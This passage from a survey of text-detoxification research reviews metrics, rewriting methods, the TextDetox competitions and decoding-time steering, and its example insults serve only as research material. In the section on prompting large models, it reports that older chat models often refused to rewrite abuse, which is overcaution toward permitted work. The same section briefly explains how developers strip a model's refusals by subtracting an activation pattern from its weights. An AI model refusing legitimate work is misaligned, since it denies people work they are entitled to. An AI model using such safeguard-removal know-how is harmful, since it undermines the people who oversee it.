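*Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) describes an earlier version in which each measure was either 0 or 1, so J was the share of rewrites that passed all three tests.

Suppose the input is "Your report is crap, do it again." These scores are invented for illustration:

| Output | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
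|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word: "Your report is, do it again." | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Copy the input | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Paraphrase: "Your report isn't good enough, please do it again." | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

J multiplies the three measures because a rewrite has to succeed on all of them to be useful. A simple average would give the copy 0.67 and the deletion 0.70, although the copy removes nothing. Multiplying sentence by sentence also prevents failures on different sentences from cancelling out. A system that copied half its inputs and replaced the rest with unrelated pleasantries could average 0.5 on both style accuracy and similarity, but its J would be close to zero.

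However, J doesn't show which measure a rewrite failed. Scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.90 give the same product as 0.60, 0.95 and 0.90, but the first rewrite is polite and has lost much of the meaning, while the second keeps the meaning and is still fairly rude. The author of the message would probably prefer the second, and the person it insults would prefer the first.

J also doesn't show how much each measure counts. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) used a weighted sum of similarity and toxicity reduction to compare rewrites where the model was told to change only marked words with rewrites where it could change the whole sentence. The marked-word rewrites won 87% of 30 comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity reduction counted. J is a product, so it has no explicit weights, but a measure that barely varies has little effect on the ranking.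 In *AraDetox*, average similarity measured with another embedding model was 0.92 to 0.93 for every dialect and both language models, although even the set of rewrites with the fewest changes needed about 94 word edits per 100 words of the original.

A system that copies its input unchanged still scores well above zero. In the 2025 competition, copying earned an average J of 0.475 across the nine languages with training data, while the best team scored 0.685. In Amharic, that team scored 0.446, lower than the 0.461 for copying.

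The formula for style accuracy may partly explain the high J. Dementieva and colleagues write that a rewrite gets full marks if it is less toxic than the reference. But *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* gives a formula that averages the probability that the rewrite is neutral with a term that equals 1 when the rewrite is no more neutral than the reference. Under that formula, a rude copy with a 5% chance of being neutral would get 0.53 for style accuracy, while a rewrite more neutral than the reference would lose up to half its marks. If the competition's code works this way, it rewarded systems for leaving some rudeness in.

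### Agreement with human ratings

Protasov and colleagues tested the old and new measures against human ratings in English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. They used 100 toxic sentences per language and the outputs of 20 systems from the 2024 competition, 16,600 pairs in all. The raters were native speakers who had completed training and passed an exam, according to Dementieva, in *Can LLMs eliminate toxicity in human and AI-generated content?*

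Raters decided which text in a pair was more toxic, if either, and whether the two meant the same thing. They also rated the fluency of each text on its own. A rewrite passed on fluency if it was at least as fluent as the original, so a garbled rewrite could pass if the original was just as garbled.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between each automatic measure and the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

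- For fluency, ChrF had a correlation of about zero in seven of the nine languages, including English. The XCOMET models did better.
- For similarity, ChrF did about as well as the embeddings, and adding the comparison with the original made little difference.
- For style accuracy, comparing the rewrite with both the original and the reference worked best in every language except English.
- For J, the 2024 formula did worst in all nine languages. The new formula did best in five. In Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian, a version without the similarity score was slightly better, probably because XCOMET already takes meaning into account.

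The new measures are an improvement, but they can still predict human ratings poorly. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations of 0.36 and 0.38 between a style classifier's scores and human ratings in its two detoxification tests. For embedding similarity, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.59.

PAN's official competition page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), claims a "perfect correlation" between translation models like XCOMET and human ratings of fluency. This is hard to believe. In Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, Protasov and colleagues found language models that matched the fluency ratings better than the competition's version of XCOMET did, yet no language model reached a correlation of even 0.35 in the organisers' own tests. The ratings are hard to predict partly because 92% of the rated pairs in the organisers' training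 data passed on fluency, which leaves little variation.

### Language models as judges

Protasov and colleagues also put the raters' questions to several language models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3. In eight of the nine languages, at least one of them judged toxicity better than the new automatic measure. The embedding measure judged similarity better in five languages. On a separate Russian dataset, the automatic measure beat the language models on toxicity, the reverse of the main test's Russian result.

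For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 12,279 rated pairs to judge toxicity and similarity. In most languages, its ratings agreed with human ratings better than those of larger models they had not trained. They also tried to train a model to judge fluency, but it approved everything. They then graded the competition a second time with the trained Llama model, still using XCOMET for fluency.

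These are the average J scores from both gradings:

| System | Nine languages: automatic | Nine languages: judge | Six new languages: automatic | Six new languages: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.822 | 0.847 | 0.783 |
| GemDetox | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.643 | 0.720 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.812 | 0.609 | 0.691 |
| ReText.Ai | 0.670 | 0.775 | 0.623 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 0.637 | 0.715 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
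| Delete listed words | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.525 |
| Copy the input | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.482 | 0.429 |

In the automatic grading, GemDetox came first in seven individual languages and on average in both groups. Its developers report that it fell to third in both groups under the judge's grading. But they counted the human references as first place only in the judge's ranking, so among the competing teams it fell from first to second. The margins were small. GemDetox led MetaDetox by 0.0002 in the nine languages under automatic grading and trailed ReText.Ai by 0.002 in the six new ones under the judge's.

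GemDetox's original lead may have come partly from how it chose its outputs. It generated three rewrites of each sentence, calculated J for each using a human reference, and submitted the one with the highest score. This helps in a contest ranked by J, but someone rewriting a new message has no reference to calculate J with.

Other systems' results changed more. A team that only prompted GPT-4o-mini rose from eighth to third among the listed teams in the new languages. In English, OpenAI's o3-mini with a simple prompt went from 0.688 to 0.893, above the human references at 0.846. This could mean that its rewrites were better than the human ones, or that the judge scores a bland style higher than people do. The organisers say that some systems also beat the references in Hebrew, but the Hebrew references score 0.528 in one of their two published tables and 0.783 in the other, and no system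 beat the higher figure.

Copying the original text still scores 0.432 with the judge. In the ratings used to train it, a rewrite exactly as toxic as the original gets half marks for toxicity.

Park compared judges with people more directly. Thirty-one people chose between the word-by-word edit and the free rewrite of 60 English sentences. They preferred the free rewrite for 39 sentences and the word-by-word edit for 15, with no clear winner for the other six. GPT-4o agreed with them on 67% of the pairs where both had a preference, and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. Because both models and the people chose the free rewrite most of the time, they would often agree by chance. After correcting for this, agreement was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and -0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

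For the sentences that Park had classed as milder, people preferred the free rewrite in 26 of the 27 decided cases, but they were almost evenly split on the harsher ones. The choices of the two model judges also failed to show this difference. Much stronger models are now available and may judge better, but the only way to know is to compare them with new human ratings.

### What the scores leave out

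Style accuracy does not measure whether the person insulted would find the rewrite respectful. The human raters in the 2024 competition gave a rewrite full marks if it was less toxic than the original, no matter how insulting it still was. In one of Park's examples, a word-by-word edit removed a swear word and left "You're a waste of space". That would probably have earned full marks, but 25 of the 31 people preferred a version saying the person didn't seem to be contributing much. In French, GemDetox similarly replaced a word for "sluts" with one for "idiots".

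Park's raters were outside readers, not the people insulted. *Alternative Speech* (2024) came a little closer by surveying nine people who had encountered hate speech online, though not necessarily as its targets. They compared suggested rewordings with counterarguments on how well each might reform the speaker. Chance and colleagues asked members of targeted groups for their views on reporting posts with slurs, but not on rewrites. A study could show people the original insult and several rewrites and ask which they would accept if the message were about them.

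The evidence is better on whether people accept rewrites of their own messages. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), people discussing a divisive topic replaced 899 of their messages with AI-suggested rephrasings. The new messages expressed more agreement and acknowledgement, and the mix of topics stayed much the same. But these were ordinary messages in a political argument, so the writers may have been less attached to their wording than someone who is deliberately insulting an opponent.

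An author may also reject a rewrite for being too polite, which J doesn't measure separately. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer complaint about a slow delivery. If a model makes it too courteous, the company's agent may not realise that the customer is angry. The researchers therefore used a classifier to sort rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite. DeepSeek-R1 removed nearly 98% of the marked toxic words, but the classifier still rated 21% of its rewrites as toxic and another 21% as polite. In *AraDetox*, three native speakers checked whether rewrites added content that the author never wrote.

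Finally, a rewrite can get a high J while keeping an offensive claim. "People from that village are born thieves" might become "People from that village have a natural tendency to take what isn't theirs". A classifier could easily rate this as neutral, and it is fluent and close to the original. Scores of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95 would give a product of 0.77, higher than for the honest paraphrase about the bad report. A rewrite that dropped the claim would score lower on similarity.

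The competition mostly avoids this problem by using only texts with some neutral content. For the Japanese test set, an annotator considered 3,488 sentences and rewrote only 600, mainly because most of the others were toxic throughout. The rules also require an output for every selected sentence, even if it is a copy of the input. The system by Khondaker and colleagues warns the user when no polite version can keep the meaning, but under these rules it would get no credit for a correct warning.

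## Methods of rewriting offensive text

The simplest programs for rewriting offensive text delete any word on a list. The most elaborate run a language model several times, with some runs proposing rewrites and others criticising them. Methods that can change more of a sentence tend to produce more natural text, but they can also change more of what the author meant. This section uses Martin's sentence about Dana, "That lazy cow has cost us two weekends", to show what each method might do with the same insult.

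### Deleting listed words

A deletion program removes every word on its list. If the list contains "cow" but not "lazy", Martin's sentence becomes "That lazy has cost us two weekends". The program adds nothing to what Martin wrote, but it removes a noun the sentence needs. Deletion works better on words that only add emphasis, such as the swear word in "What the f--- is this about?"

Lists of offensive terms vary greatly in length. For the 2025 TextDetox competition, Dementieva and colleagues compiled 141,000 entries for Russian, 3,390 for English and 133 for Hindi. Russian needs many entries partly because its words change their endings. A program can manage with fewer if it also looks for listed strings inside longer words. It can then remove either the whole word or only the listed part, which can leave a stray "er". *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification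 2025* (Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. Removing the whole word gave a higher joint score (J) in English (0.473 against 0.430), while removing only the listed part did better in Ukrainian (0.694 against 0.581).

Deletion also ignores context, which is the main weakness of word-list detectors. Totok and colleagues note that the Tatar word for "dog" is an insult but also appears in an admiring exclamation about someone's skill. Another Tatar word, literally "christened", is a strong insult among Muslims but neutral or even positive among Christians.

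### Masking a word and filling the gap

A masking program replaces the offensive word with a blank and uses a model such as BERT to predict which words would fit. The result is usually grammatical. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale et al., 2021) uses BERT to replace toxic words with non-toxic ones. However, many words can fit the same blank, and some change the meaning or add a new insult. In "That lazy ___ has cost us two weekends", "person" would be acceptable, "dog" would be a new insult, and with "decision" the sentence would no longer refer to a person.

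One team in the 2024 competition used masking for seven languages. Its program found words typical of toxic text, hid them and had a model fill the gaps. In the human ratings reported in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024), masking beat plain deletion only in German and Hindi, and in Spanish it scored 0.20 against 0.55 for deletion. Replacing a toxic word with the wrong word can therefore be worse than deleting it, because readers can often guess what was deleted.

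### Steering a paraphraser

A paraphraser rewrites the whole sentence, but an ordinary one is not trained to remove insults. Totok and colleagues tried three versions of a paraphrasing model trained on everyday English. The best scored 0.208, lower than the 0.353 scored by copying the input unchanged.

Dale and colleagues added a second language model, trained on toxic and neutral text, to influence each word as the paraphraser generates it. In simplified form, each candidate for the next word gets this score:

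score(word) = P(word, given the original and the rewrite so far) × P(neutral style, given the rewrite so far and the word)^w

The weight w sets how much the style model affects the choice of each word. Suppose the rewrite so far is "We lost two weekends because of that lazy", and w is 1. The paraphraser gives "cow" a probability of 0.50 and "person" 0.20. The style model estimates a 5% chance that the text is neutral with "cow" and an 80% chance with "person". Multiplying the two probabilities gives "cow" a score of 0.025 and "person" a score of 0.16, so the system chooses "person".

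This method needs toxic texts and neutral texts, but nobody has to rewrite one into the other. But complaints are common in toxic text, so the style model may also penalize words that only express a complaint. Giving the style model a high weight could turn Martin's sentence into "She kept us busy for two weekends", which is pleasant but no longer blames Dana, while the insult may remain if the weight is low.

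### Training on human rewrites

ParaDetox, a collection published by Logacheva and colleagues in 2022, contains human rewrites of more than 10,000 toxic English sentences. Crowd workers rewrote each sentence politely or skipped it if they thought this was impossible. In separate tasks, workers then checked whether the two versions meant the same thing and whether the new one was still offensive. Researchers can train a model to predict the human rewrite from the original, so the model learns from examples when to delete a word and when to replace it. When Totok and colleagues trained their paraphraser on ParaDetox, its best score rose from 0.208 to 0.606.

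Khondaker and colleagues note that ParaDetox rewrites often change very little and may only delete the strongest words. A model trained on them might produce "That lazy person has cost us two weekends". This keeps Martin's complaint and removes the worst word, but Dana might not see much improvement.

Such a model can also fail on unfamiliar text. In Khondaker and colleagues' tests, a model trained on ParaDetox produced non-toxic output for 90% of ParaDetox's own test sentences but only 68% of texts from other platforms. It produced good rewrites for only two of 15 texts with disguised swear words, such as swear words with a letter replaced by a symbol.

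Human rewrites are expensive, so some teams translate existing ones. Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, translated 19,700 English pairs into eight languages with Google Translate. Translation made many toxic sentences neutral and many neutral ones toxic. After the researchers removed these and any translations that had changed the meaning, 7,555 pairs remained in Spanish and 1,323 in Amharic. Translation therefore helped least in Amharic, which was already among the languages with the least data.

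They used the translated and human pairs to train mT0-XL, a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). For each sentence, the program generated ten rewrites, shortlisted five and chose the one with the highest product of similarity and non-toxicity scores. They then trained the model further on its own chosen and rejected rewrites, which raised the average J from 0.515 to 0.523.

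Some of the chosen rewrites contain errors that a similarity score can easily miss. One original expressed a hope that Turks were "not dumb enough" to hand something over, but the chosen rewrite stated as fact that Turkish people "are not naive enough". Another rewrite changed "Nat" to "Nate", so it told readers to ignore a different person.

### Prompting a large model

A large language model can rewrite text from an instruction, with or without a few examples. The system in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* uses a four-step prompt. For Martin's sentence, the model would identify "lazy cow" as toxic, note that Martin blames Dana's laziness for two lost weekends, write something like "Her lack of effort has cost us two weekends", and check the result for remaining abuse. The prompt also includes the three most similar sentences from the training data, with their rewrites, and a word-list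 program marks the offensive words.

Adding examples to the model with 4 billion parameters raised J by 0.022 in the nine languages with human pairs and lowered it by 0.015 in the six without. Adding the four-step instructions to the model with 12 billion parameters raised J by 0.007 in both groups. Later training on human, translated and model-written pairs raised it more, by 0.042 in the first group and 0.050 in the second. The developers credit the examples with a gain of 0.081 and the instructions with 0.088, but both figures are misleading because they compare the larger model with the smaller one when it had no examples.

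Some older chat models refused to rewrite abuse. Khondaker and colleagues found that a chat version of Llama 2 gave non-toxic output 98% of the time, but mainly because it often apologised and declined. The system that human raters ranked first in 2024 used a version of Llama 3 with its refusals disabled. Developers disable refusals by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies them and subtracting it from the model's weights.

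Prompted models also miss slang. A Chilean post, apparently about a pet, used "mi perra" (my dog, but also an insult for a woman) and the vulgar phrase "vale pico". GemDetox changed the dog into a girlfriend and kept the vulgar phrase. GemDetox's developers also found that about 30% of the Amharic outputs they checked were ungrammatical or meaningless.

Large models can also reword everything. The rewrites of Arabic dialects in *AraDetox* changed nearly every word, even in the most conservative set. A model might turn Martin's words into "It's disappointing that we lost two weekends to delays", which is polite but leaves out whom he blames.

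### Proposing and criticising rewrites

A program that generates several rewrites needs a way to choose between them. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) uses one small language model in three roles. The minimal editor changes only the offensive words, the tone rewriter makes the text firm but civil, and the paraphraser restructures the sentence. The same model then scores each rewrite separately for toxicity, preserved meaning and fluency, without information about which role produced it.

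AMEND rejects any rewrite with S below 0.72 or F below 0.70. It ranks the others by this formula:

U = 0.55 × (1 − T) + 0.30 × S + 0.15 × F

Here are three possible rewrites of Martin's sentence, with invented scores:

| Role | Rewrite | T | S | F | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal editor | That lazy person has cost us two weekends. | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Tone rewriter | Her lack of effort has cost us two whole weekends. | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
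| Paraphraser | We worked two weekends because of a delay. | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The paraphraser's version has the highest U, but AMEND rejects it because it loses too much of the meaning, and selects the tone rewriter's version instead. If the toxicity check still finds offensive words in the selected version, the minimal editor tries once to repair them. AMEND accepts the repair only if it passes both thresholds and either lowers toxicity or leaves fewer offensive words.

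Wang tested the system on 100 ParaDetox sentences, three times each. Choosing among the three roles scored 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single role. Allowing up to three full rounds raised the score only to 0.595, a difference that could be due to chance. On another 100 sentences, a single targeted repair scored 0.660, up to three rounds scored 0.611, and simply masking listed words scored 0.276. Most of the benefit of extra computing therefore seems to come from several different first drafts.

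However, Wang did not compare the three roles with three drafts from a single role, so the gain may come from having more drafts to choose from. No experiment isolated the effect of the thresholds or of hiding the roles from the critics. The scores came from simple automatic measures. A rewrite counted as non-toxic if it contained no word from a list of toxic words, even if its claims were insulting. The repair version took 38 seconds per sentence on an Apple computer, which is too slow for a chat but acceptable for a complaint or an email.

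### The 2024 and 2025 competitions

PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, ran TextDetox in 2024 and 2025. The first covered nine languages. Each had 1,000 human pairs, 400 for development and 600 for testing, and English and Russian had thousands more for training. These are some of the joint scores from the human raters:

| System | Nine languages | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
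| Human rewrites | 0.851 | 0.885 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| Llama 3 with refusals disabled, ten examples | 0.774 | 0.864 | 0.534 | 0.863 |
| SmurfCat (mT0-XL trained on pairs) | 0.741 | 0.832 | 0.598 | 0.683 |
| Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, with examples | 0.654 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.340 |
| Delete listed words | 0.560 | 0.470 | 0.426 | 0.653 |
| mT5 trained on 400 pairs per language | 0.541 | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.601 |
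| Translate to English, rewrite, translate back | 0.411 | 0.726 | 0.344 | 0.326 |

The best systems matched or beat the human rewrites in English, Spanish and German, but no system did so in Chinese or Hindi. Kimi came first in English and Chinese and close to last in Hindi, so a system that does well in English can do poorly in another language. Deletion beat the trained mT5 model in six of the nine languages. A few hundred training pairs were evidently too few for mT5 to learn each language's insults.

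SmurfCat won the automatic ranking, and the modified Llama 3 came only sixth. Rykov and colleagues had chosen SmurfCat's rewrites with the same toxicity classifier and similarity model that the organisers used for scoring. They had also trained on the toxic sentences in the test set, but not on the human rewrites of them. This probably raised the automatic score more than it improved the rewrites, and Dementieva and colleagues warn that some teams had fitted their systems to the automatic measures.

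In 2025 the organisers used SmurfCat's model as a baseline. Only four teams beat it on average in the original nine languages, and one of them matched it in every language except Chinese. The baseline scored 0.675, ahead of GPT-4 with a simple prompt and 0.010 behind the winner, GemDetox. GemDetox scored well below the human rewrites, although most of that gap disappeared when a language model regraded the entries.

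The 2025 competition added six languages for which the organisers supplied no training pairs. One was Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. These are the automatic scores:

| Language | Copy the input | SmurfCat's model | GPT-4, simple prompt | Best team | Human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.653 | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.918 |
| French | 0.447 | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.802 | 0.905 |
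| Japanese | 0.440 | 0.582 | 0.637 | 0.674 | 0.884 |
| Tatar | 0.510 | 0.580 | 0.468 | 0.617 | 0.825 |
| Hebrew | 0.425 | 0.415 | 0.513 | 0.531 | 0.772 |
| Hinglish | 0.419 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.511 | 0.781 |

SmurfCat's model did well in Italian and French, probably because it learned from Spanish pairs. In Hinglish, both the model and GPT-4 scored lower than a program that left the text unchanged. GemDetox came first in every new language except Tatar. Its developers made their own training data by translating all 3,600 human pairs from the original nine languages into each of the six new ones.

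Totok and colleagues won in Tatar by combining a word list with SmurfCat's model. The combination scored 0.617, compared with 0.580 for the model alone and 0.573 for deletion alone. The researchers conclude that dictionary methods work best for languages with little data, which is a broader claim than these scores support.

Two other teams' results suggest that word lists can also help large models with unfamiliar slang. Both teams prompted GPT-4o-mini with examples, but one also supplied a copy of each sentence with the listed words masked. That team scored higher in Tatar (0.516 against 0.452) and Hinglish (0.470 against 0.422), but much lower in English (0.583 against 0.726). The prompts differed in other ways too, so the masks may not explain all of the differences in scores.

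### When polite wording is not enough

The competition scores cover only texts already judged possible to rewrite, and such texts can be a minority. For the Hindi data, the organisers left out posts labelled as hate speech, and a researcher then marked 1,007 of the remaining 2,328 profane or offensive posts as suitable. For the French data, a language model rejected about half of the most toxic sentences in one collection and 22% of the less toxic ones. A system that receives every message on a platform will therefore encounter many non-detoxifiable texts, which cannot be reworded neutrally without losing their meaning.

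Some toxic texts can't be made non-toxic without changing their meaning. Earlier researchers left these texts out of their training data. Khondaker and colleagues kept them when they built DetoxLLM, training the rewriting model to produce a non-toxic version anyway, and the system warns users about such texts. To decide when to warn, the researchers trained a BERT model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts that ChatGPT had labelled as having the same or different meanings.

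The test set contained human rewrites, which should not trigger a warning, and machine rewrites of texts that people had been unable to detoxify, which should. The BERT model classified 83% of them correctly. A BERT model trained on ordinary paraphrases reached 79%, so the special training helped only a little. With roughly one wrong decision in six, users would see unnecessary warnings and get no warning about some changes of meaning.

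People rated 68% of DetoxLLM's rewrites as good, compared with 41% for a smaller model trained on ParaDetox. But a model of the same size as DetoxLLM, trained on ParaDetox, had a higher joint score on texts from other platforms (0.60 against 0.55). DetoxLLM removed more toxicity (96% of its outputs were non-toxic, against 73%) but kept less of the meaning (a similarity of 0.58, against 0.85). Khondaker and colleagues prefer DetoxLLM because they consider removing toxicity more important than avoiding a few changes, which is reasonable for a public forum but not for a formal complaint.

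In the paper's main example, the original text swears at the staff of the TSA, the American airport security agency, and calls them thieves. The rewrite calls them "incredibly frustrating and unprofessional" and omits the accusation of theft, although the paper presents it as an ordinary rewrite. The omission is better for the staff if the accusation is false, but worse for a passenger who really was robbed.

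Keeping an accusation has the opposite risk of harming the person accused. Suppose a customer writes, "That thieving cow at the till pocketed my change," and a rewriting system suggests, "The cashier deliberately kept my change." The rewrite is polite and preserves the claim, so DetoxLLM's check for changed meaning should give no warning. That check protects the author, but if the cashier merely miscounted, she could still lose her job. The polite version may even do her more harm, because a manager is more likely to believe a calm complaint than an angry one.

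A better system would ask the customer what happened. A complaint such as "My change was £5 short, and the cashier wouldn't check the till" gives the manager something to investigate without claiming to know the cashier's motive. This claim is weaker than the original, so the customer should decide whether to send it.

Stereotypes cause a similar problem. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) classifies comments from software forums, and its examples of milder abuse include one that calls a post a nice example of "a bad Indian question". If the system rephrased this as "Developers from India often find it hard to write clear questions", the person who asked would still be judged by nationality, and other Indian users might get fewer answers. If the problem is that the post contains no code, the system can suggest "Please add the code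 that causes the error" and tell the commenter that it has left out the remark about nationality.

### Keeping the anger

Rewriting can also remove too much, making an angry person sound courteous. Wang and colleagues built ToxiRewriteCN, a set of 1,556 Chinese examples, to test whether models can remove abuse without doing this. The examples include ordinary sentences, insults disguised with emojis or similar-sounding characters, and conversations. Each has a human-approved rewrite and a list of the offensive words.

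The researchers started with 5,132 texts that had passed several filters, including one for hate speech. Alibaba's model Qwen-Max drafted the rewrites, with instructions to keep the emotional tone and change only the toxic parts. Three native speakers reviewed the drafts and discarded 2,856 texts as too toxic to rewrite and 709 as not toxic. Of the remaining 1,567 drafts, they accepted 482 unchanged and corrected 1,085, or more than two thirds. A final check removed another 11.

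The researchers then gave the same task to 17 models. They measured how many of the listed words each model removed and used their classifier to judge the tone of the rewrites. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Offensive words removed | Rated toxic | Rated neutral | Rated polite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 18.3% | 67.2% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.3% | 30.6% | 62.0% | 7.5% |
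| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 94.5% | 38.5% | 56.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.4% | 35.0% | 43.4% | 21.5% |

GPT-4o had the largest share of neutral rewrites, but a third of its output was either toxic or too polite. The models with the fewest polite rewrites were among those with the most toxic ones. Llama 3 8B did badly on both, so a small model can leave abuse in some messages and add unwanted courtesy to others. Wang and colleagues found that multi-turn conversations were the most difficult, because the abuse may build up over several messages. All these models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better.

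The classifier measures anger imperfectly. It has no category for text that is angry but not abusive, so "Her lack of effort has cost us two whole weekends" and "The work took two weekends" could both count as neutral, although only the first is still a complaint. It may also label angry text as abusive. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed all the listed words from 98% of its rewrites, yet the classifier rated 31% of them toxic. Some may have contained abuse that was not on the list, and others may only have sounded angry. Native speakers could settle this by rating anger and abuse separately in each rewrite.

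The system that Cheriyan and colleagues designed for software forums avoids some of these problems by letting commenters choose the new wording. When someone writes an offensive comment, it highlights the offensive words, names the type of offence and suggests several alternatives that keep the negative tone. For a comment that swears about an unexplained "phantom downvote", the suggestions include "Why the pointless phantom downvote?" and "Why the same phantom downvote?" The second implies that it has happened before. The commenter can notice this and choose "pointless", whereas a program that replaced the comment automatically might use "same".

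The system's detectors had an average F1 of 0.85, and a study with 30 participants found the system easy to use and effective at reducing offensive language. It relies partly on Perspective to confirm serious offences, so it will need a different detector once Perspective closes.

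## How models are made to revise their own drafts

A language model can write something offensive even when the user's message contains nothing offensive. Methods meant to prevent this reduce toxicity scores, sometimes by more than half, but early versions also made models worse at handling text by and about minorities.

### Harmless prompts, toxic continuations

Much of this research relies on a test from 2020, when most language models only continued a text and had not been trained to answer people. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 English sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and gave the first half to a model as a prompt. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scored them.

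The researchers reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. If a prompt's worst continuation scored 0.70 and the other 24 scored 0.05, the prompt would contribute 0.70 to the average in the first measure and count toward the share in the second.

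Even prompts that Perspective rated as harmless often led to toxic text. Across five models, the toxicity probability for these prompts ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. For GPT-3, it was 0.50, and the expected maximum toxicity was 0.52. Some of the harmless prompts that caused the worst results ended in an opening quotation mark or an unfinished phrase such as "full of".

These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they overstate the toxicity a user would see in a single continuation. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a 2.7% chance would produce a toxicity probability of 0.50. Even a 2.7% chance is too high for a product with millions of users.

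Gehman and colleagues also tried several remedies on GPT-2, which started at 0.48 for harmless prompts. Banning a list of offensive words reduced this only to 0.43. Further training on about 150,000 documents with low toxicity scores reduced it to 0.23. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, reduced it to 0.17, but took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone.

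### Steering the choice of each word

A language model gives every possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, changed these scores with the help of two smaller or equally large models. They trained the "expert" on 1.4 million comments that no rater had called toxic, and the "anti-expert" on 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had called toxic. The adjusted score for each word is:

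adjusted score = base score + α × (expert score − anti-expert score)

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and the researchers used 2. Suppose the model has written "That lazy" and is choosing between two words. These scores are invented:

| Next word | Base | Expert | Anti-expert | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 2.5) = 0.0 |
| person | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 + 2 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 3.0 |

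If "cow" and "person" were the only candidates, the base model would choose "cow" 73% of the time. After the adjustment, it would choose "cow" 5% of the time.

Both added models learned from online comments, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of what is typical of comments in general and leaves mostly the difference between toxic and non-toxic ones. When the researchers used the base model in place of a separate expert, the results were worse on toxicity, fluency and variety.

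On 10,000 harmless prompts, DExperts reduced GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, rose from 25 to 32. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words at each step. Human raters found the output as fluent as GPT-2's and judged it less toxic 10% more often than the reverse. This gain is much smaller than the one in the automatic scores, but the raters compared single continuations, most of which would have been harmless anyway, while the automatic measure counts the worst of 25.

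DExperts needs only the base model's scores, so people can use it on a model they cannot retrain. Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which revealed scores for only the 100 most likely words, and toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. An anti-expert trained in about three minutes on about 650 toxic comments also worked reasonably well, so a community could build one from the abuse it receives. However, *DExperts* tested only a few base models, and *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a competing method, found that the effect of DExperts varied considerably between models.

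### What steering did to dialect

Steering depends on examples that people have labelled as toxic, and those labels can be biased against African American English. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 after four kinds of detoxification. They used pairs of harmless tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in what they call White-Aligned English, along with harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

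They first measured each model's perplexity on the tweets, which is higher when the model predicts them less well. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification increased the gap. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. With the strongest setting of GeDi, another method that reweights each word, it was almost 400 times as high.

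Crowd workers also judged the detoxified models' continuations worse than GPT-2's own on topic, fluency and style when the prompt was in African American English. All of the detoxified models tended to change the subject. For example, when given the start of a story about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, GeDi wrote gibberish about an unlimited number of visitors.

Xu and colleagues blame the training data. They point out that raters are biased against African American English, and that toxic comments often target minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in the toxic examples. A model trained on such data to avoid toxic text also learns to avoid the dialect and the groups' names. The researchers suggest that speakers of the dialect might have to switch to standard English to get useful answers.

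### Training on critiques and revisions

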